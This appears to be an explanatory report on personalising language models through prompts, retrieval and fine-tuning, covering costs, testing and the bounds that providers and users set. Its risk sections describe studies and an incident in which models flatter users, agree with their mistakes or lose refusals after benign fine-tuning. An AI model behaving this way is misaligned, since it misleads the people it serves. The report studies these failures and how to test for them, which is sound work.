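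Readers with the same training as the writers preferred the style of the human passages to that of the prompted ones, with odds of about six to one. After fine-tuning, the odds were about eight to one in favour of the model. Fine-tuning raised the typical author's win rate by 34 points for style and 13 for quality, and the style improved for 29 of the 30 authors. Training the model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author.

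More text in the prompt might not have closed the gap. In tests of style imitation, *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts per author and got the best results with five. Training can use far more text. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion study, fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting.

The 34-point difference may not carry over to an ordinary user. Few people have written several books. Authors with more text did not benefit more within the range tested, but even the smallest collection was a complete body of work. The prompted passages came from three models and the tuned ones only from GPT-4o, so part of the difference may be between models. Readers also judged resemblance to a published style rather than whether a draft would save its author work.

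None of these studies establishes how much worse personalisation is without access to the weights for the models of late 2026. Results with older models suggest that retrieval captures most of the gain on labels and short texts, but results with GPT-4o suggest that it can miss much of a distinctive style.

### Training an open-weight model instead

Someone who wants the weights can switch to an open-weight model but may give up some general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days by taking an open-weight model's score on a common index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed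 model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Other estimates are less favourable to open models. The research group Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, a gap in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. If developers tune their models to do well on public benchmarks, the private figure is more reliable.

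The models that customers can easily train may be even further behind. Ergo's weights, of which there are about 1.1 trillion, would take up 2.2 TB at 16 bits each. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists two dozen models that its service can train, including Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B, but not Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo. The service offers supervised fine-tuning and distillation for these models but not tuning on preference pairs, so a customer who wants that would need another service or their own machines.

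Hosted training removes much of the work. The customer uploads a file of examples, with a prompt and an ideal answer on each line. They then choose a model, the number of passes through the data, and either an adapter or full training where the model supports both. Most of the models accept examples of up to 8,192 tokens. The service saves up to ten versions of the tuned weights from different stages of training, so the customer can test an earlier version if the last one has overfitted.

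Unlike a tuned closed model, a tuned open-weight model can be kept in the customer's own storage and run elsewhere. The customer can keep using it after the provider retires the base model, but is responsible for running it, testing its safety and deciding when to move to a newer one.

Running a personalised model may cost more than training it. Suppose the machine it needs costs $1 an hour, or about $730 a month. A support desk with 15,000 requests a month would pay about 5 cents per request. One person making 150 requests a month would pay nearly $5 per request, unless many people shared the machine.

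Whether switching to a tuned open-weight model is worthwhile depends on the task. A model several months behind can probably write a good refund email, so a better match in style may be worth more than extra ability. For difficult legal or scientific questions, ability is more likely to matter more. The test should compare the tuned model with the best closed model given a carefully written prompt, using steps 3 and 5 above. Comparing the tuned model only with its own generic version leaves out what the customer gave up by switching.

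### One person with 20 comparisons

In this case, the best option is to put a profile in a closed model's prompt. Twenty choices are too few to train a language model safely, and a scorer could learn from them only if somebody had already trained shared rewards on other people's choices.

The person can ask the model to summarise the 20 choices, then correct the summary themselves and add up to five samples of their own writing. All 20 choices can go into the profile because the test will use new requests. At two comparisons a day, the test would take 24 days to detect a win rate of 70% and 97 days to detect one of 60%.

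Most people don't need to wait that long. A profile takes almost no effort to make and is easy to delete, so it is reasonable to keep one that wins 12 comparisons out of 20, even though this proves little. Someone who also has years of emails and cares a lot about sounding like themselves could try training an adapter on them, as a separate project with much more data than the 20 comparisons.

### A firm with 10,000 preference pairs

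The firm has enough data to train a model, but it should start with a prompt. Staff can write a style guide, add a few good replies, and give both to the best closed model they can use. They should then compare the model's answers with the preferred answers from about 100 of the old pairs. If an older model wrote those pairs, the new model may already write better answers than the preferred ones, and training it on those pairs could make it worse.

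If the old answers are still reliable, the firm can set aside the latest 1,000 pairs for testing and train an open-weight model on the other 9,000 with direct preference optimisation. The 1,000 held-out pairs can be used to measure a scorer's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. They don't show whether the tuned model writes better replies, so staff should compare its replies with the prompted closed model's on at least 194 new requests, without knowing which model wrote each reply. They should also check that both models state the firm's policies correctly.

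A tuned model that wins 60% of the time may well be worth the cost of hosting and maintenance. If the result is close to 50%, the prompt is the better choice, because staff can change it in minutes and move it to a new model. Either way, the firm should keep the pairs, because a later model may make training worthwhile.

### A service with a million users

If a service has a million users, most will have short histories, and retrieval works better than personal adapters for those users. A sensible default is to put a short profile and a few retrieved items in the prompt, and to use the generic model for anyone who has no history yet. This works with a closed model, but it becomes expensive. If the personal material adds 1,000 tokens to each prompt and each user makes five requests a day, the extra 5 billion tokens cost $5,000 a day at an assumed $1 per million tokens.

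At that scale, training an open-weight model could save money, but training a separate adapter for each person is a poor way to do it. Salemi and Zamani's smallest adapters take up 55 MB each, or 55 TB for a million people. LINEUP stores 16 bytes per person, or 16 MB in total, plus about 151 MB of shared parts and the users' histories. It also works for new users. Given one past item, it chose the right news category 80.6% of the time, compared with 78.3% without personalisation and 82.2% with the full history. These results come from Llama 2 7B predicting labels, so the service should run a trial on a current model before committing.

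One comparison from each of 194 randomly chosen users would be enough to detect an average win rate of 60% for the personalised model. But the average can be that high even if a large minority always prefer the generic answer. To check for such a minority, the service needs about 20 comparisons from each person in a smaller sample. A random sample of 194 would also include only about four people from a group that makes up 2% of users, so the service has to recruit such groups separately to find out whether personalisation works for them.

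## Risks of personalisation and who sets its bounds

A blind comparison shows which answer a person prefers, but people sometimes prefer an answer that is bad for them or for others. A personalised model can therefore do well in every comparison and still cause harm.

### Flattery

Someone who shows a model a weak business plan may prefer praise to a list of faults. If they keep choosing praise, a reward model trained on their choices will score praise highly, and training the language model against that reward model produces more of it. A profile can have a similar effect without any training, because it gives the model clues about what the person hopes to hear. Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy.

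In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as inappropriate only when the model endorses something it should have corrected or questioned. They generated 3,298 messages, each designed to prompt a model to agree inappropriately with a particular invented user. Fourteen models answered the messages with and without different kinds of text placed before them. A judge model, which had matched human labels about 92% of the time, decided which answers agreed inappropriately.

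| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 points |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 points |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation about science, maths and coding | +2.42 points |
| A long conversation with this or another user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
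| A long conversation about science, maths and coding, no profile | −1.45 points |

With no added text, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of the messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, and with 17% and 14% of those from more open users. The average was about 22%, and adding the user's own profile raised it by about a third. The increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The messages were designed to provoke agreement, so these figures measure sensitivity to a profile, not how often the models flatter people in everyday use.

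*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the real chat histories of 38 students, who had each sent a chatbot about 90 requests over two weeks. Five models gave personal advice with and without this history, and a judge model checked whether the advice pointed out any wrongdoing by the user. Adding a memory profile increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. Together with the result for Claude 4.6 Opus, this suggests that a model can use a profile without becoming much more sycophantic.

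Fine-tuning on people's ratings can also make a model more sycophantic. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared a generic Llama 3.1 8B with two versions tuned on the PRISM ratings, one of which also had a learned vector for each person. People rated the tuned versions 4 to 6 points higher out of 100, and the personal vectors accounted for only about 1.5 of those points. A judge model scored the tuned versions 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a 10-point scale and 0.63 higher for acting like a friend. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, so sycophancy would explain only about one point of the tuned versions' lead.

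In three large sets of preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the chosen answer was usually no more agreeable than the rejected one. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, people in one dataset clearly favoured the more agreeable answer, while those in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Before training on a person's preference pairs, it is therefore worth checking how often they chose the answer that went along with a mistake in the request.

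An AI judge can introduce flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed one of 20 values, such as supportiveness. Emphasising the value produced more inappropriate agreement every time, by an average of 3 points and by 6 for supportiveness. They had picked values likely to cause this problem, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects. Still, a customer whose instructions to a judge ask for a "supportive" assistant should specify that support includes pointing out mistakes.

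### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

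OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. Two days later, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The next day it began to restore the previous version.

That update used ratings from many people, but a model trained on one person's approval could fail in the same way, with no other reward to counteract the failure. The person's own comparisons might not reveal the problem, because that person could like the flattering answers. A better test is to include a known mistake in some requests and count how often the generic and personalised versions correct it. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation in systems with memory, adds false claims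 about what the user has told the model before.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a request calls for correction or disagreement. Software can easily leave out a profile or a separate adapter, but it has to recognise such requests, and people who are mistaken rarely say so. Putting more text between the profile and the request also reduced flattery, but Guo and colleagues found that models then become worse at following preferences that should apply. Limiting the profile to style would probably help, since it gives the model fewer beliefs to agree with.

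### Weakened safeguards

Developers train models to refuse some requests and to take care with others, such as a message from someone in distress. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce this behaviour. When a model is fine-tuned to imitate someone's emails, the loss measures only how well it imitates them, so its safeguards can weaken even if every email is harmless.

Tuning a model for an innocent-sounding preference can change more than its style. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. This finding is relevant because a person might well ask for a warm tone, though it does not measure lost refusals.

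Fine-tuning can erode a model's safe behaviour as it erodes other skills, and the same remedies apply. These are testing the model before and after fine-tuning, and replay, which here means including examples of safe behaviour in the training data. However, tests can only find the kinds of failure they cover.

If each person has a separate adapter, testing them all may be too expensive. Suppose one adapter in 1,000 has lost an important safeguard. A random sample of 1,000 adapters would include no faulty ones 37% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 would include none 5% of the time. This is another reason to prefer a few shared adapters, which an operator can test thoroughly. Profiles and local scorers avoid this risk because they leave the language model's weights unchanged.

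### Where personal data end up

The privacy risk depends on who receives the person's data and how hard the data are to remove.

| Route | What the model's provider receives | Where else personal data remain | How to remove an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile or past items in a closed model's prompt | The request and the selected items | In the stored history and profile | Delete it from both, and from the provider's records if possible |
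| Provider's fine-tuning service | The training file and later requests | In the tuned model, which the provider holds | Delete it from the file and retrain |
| Adapter on a self-hosted open-weight model | Nothing | In the history and the adapter | Delete it from the history and retrain |
| Local scorer with a closed model | The requests and any past items in the prompt | In the preference pairs and the scorer | Delete it from the pairs and retrain |

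A local scorer keeps the person's choices private, but not their requests, which may be more revealing. Methods such as HYDRA also put retrieved items in the closed model's prompt, which gives up some of that privacy. Running an open-weight model avoids sending anything to a provider, but if a company runs it for its users, they have to trust that company instead. An adapter can also reproduce facts from its training data, so its owner should protect it as carefully as the emails it was trained on.

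A user's history can reveal things they never stated. In Jain and colleagues' study, participants judged GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences about their political views at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. Participants could delete any request they didn't want to share, but removed only 14 of roughly 3,400. They may have avoided sensitive topics because they knew researchers would see the data. Even so, a service can't rely on users to go through their own histories.

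Personalisation may also affect what people share. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, a summary of a survey the person had filled in, or no personal information. How close people felt to it and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice, and the conversation summaries had different effects from the survey. A service that adds memory should therefore check whether its users start to disclose more than they intended.

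One remedy is to limit what the system stores. *HEAMS* (2026) tests memory systems with written rules, such as one against keeping health information, which would cover a user's medication schedule. Separate rules can keep a stored item out of an answer. A language model interprets the rules and can make mistakes. It also has to keep or drop each entry as a whole, so if one message mentions both a diagnosis and a preference for short answers, the system loses the preference too. A storage rule also doesn't stop the original message from reaching the provider.

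### Stereotyping and narrowing

A service with no record of a new user's preferences may guess them from the user's age, gender or country. This treats everyone in a group alike, which is the averaging problem on a smaller scale, and it puts people into categories they did not choose.

PRISM-X suggests that guessing people's preferences from their demographics can be worse than not guessing at all. Answers from models given only demographic details were rated 52 out of 100 on average, compared with 59 when the prompt also included a summary of the person's preferences. Taken together, the prompted models scored 3.6 points below the generic model. Their shorter answers explain much of the gap, so stereotyping may not be the main cause. Still, the result does not support using demographics instead of asking people what they prefer.

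The obvious remedy is to ask the person a few questions and use the generic model until they have answered. Answering takes some effort, and people who differ most from the default may have to do the most work to correct it.

A model that knows a person well can keep confirming what they already think. Jain and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a four-point scale, how closely a model's explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Ratings were 0.25 to 0.5 points higher when the model had inferred those views correctly. The study was too short to show whether participants' views became narrower.

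Evidence on persuasion is mixed too. Akbulut and colleagues cite Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found that tailoring political arguments to a person added little compared with using a larger model or different rhetoric. They also cite Matz and colleagues (2024), who found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive.

An operator can keep political views out of the profile and tell the model to cover the main positions, whoever is asking. But adapting an explanation to its reader often means leaving something out. The simplified answer about gene editing, for example, omitted the germline question, which some readers would consider the most important part.

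### Three tiers of limits

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024) proposes three tiers of decisions about personalisation, in which a choice at a lower tier can't override a limit set at a higher one.

1. **Society** sets legal limits through national or international law. For example, nobody may personalise a model to produce child abuse material or incite genocide.
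2. **The provider** sets further limits on legal behaviour that may harm society or that people disagree about. One company might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another allows only more centrist positions.
3. **The user** decides everything that remains, such as the reading level, the style and what the model remembers.

An earlier version, *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), lets the provider set requirements as well as restrictions. For instance, a provider could require every version of its model to correct dangerous medical errors.

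The tiers determine whose instructions prevail in a conflict, but not how much the provider should let the user decide. Few people would object to a user choosing short answers, or to a provider refusing to help with a serious crime. Flattery and political slant are harder cases because they are usually legal and may harm mainly the user who asked for them.

### User control and provider limits

The argument for user control starts with the fact that a generic model isn't neutral. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers have typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who worked under rules written by a few researchers. A user who changes the model's behaviour replaces somebody else's preferences with their own. Adults already choose their newspapers and friends, so a provider needs a good reason to overrule their choice of assistant.

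The best argument against letting users set the bounds is that they may choose things they would not endorse on reflection. PRISM-X participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic answers, and users in OpenAI's trial liked the April 2025 update. Users' choices can also harm others, for example if they adapt a model to write abusive comments for them to post.

This reply is stronger against preferences a system infers than against those a person states. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a paper on choosing arguments for public deliberation, contrasts a system's private model of the user with a published setting that the user picks. Someone who picks "gentle criticism" from a menu knows why the criticism is gentle and can change the setting, whereas someone whose assistant has gradually learned to stop criticising them may never notice.

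Providers have a case for setting limits because they can see patterns of misuse across many customers and because laws change slowly. Fixed limits are also easier to test. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* gives predictability as a reason for having a few absolute rules, but acknowledges that rigid rules can work badly in unforeseen situations.

The strongest objection to letting providers set the bounds is that they have their own interests to protect. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits Anthropic with unusual openness but notes that the company's interests generally take precedence over users'. Publishing the rules lets people criticise them or choose another provider, but it gives users no vote. Providers can also do little to enforce limits on open-weight models, because whoever runs the weights can train them further.

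On balance, provider limits on personalisation are easiest to justify when the harm falls on other people. When it falls mainly on the user, a visible setting and an honest default would address much of the concern and let users keep the choice.

### What Claude's published rules allow

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, shows how one provider divides decisions about the bounds of personalisation. It sets out how Anthropic wants its general-access models to treat users and operators (the businesses that build on Claude).

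| Matter | What the user or business may decide |
|---|---|
| Tone, length and format | Users can set these through instructions and styles |
| How a product works | Businesses can make reasonable decisions without justifying them |
| How to do one's own work | Claude may voice concerns, but should respect the user's choice |
| Claude's opinions on contested political topics | Claude withholds them by default, but can discuss the arguments |
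| Honesty | Claude should basically never lie, even to be kind |
| Serious help with a biological weapons attack | Nobody may unlock this |

Under these rules, a novelist can ask Claude for gentle feedback, but Claude should not call a weak chapter brilliant. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to avoid flattering people or encouraging reliance they would not endorse on reflection. This goes further than preventing harm to others, but the novelist can still ignore the feedback.

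Customers must also follow a separate usage policy. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the version in force since 12 November prohibits deceptive political and commercial campaigns. A firm may therefore give Claude its own brand voice but may not use that voice to run a network of fake customers.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly separates top-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority, as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains.

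Published rules describe how a company intends its model to behave, but the model may behave differently. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge this about Claude. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic April 2025 update.
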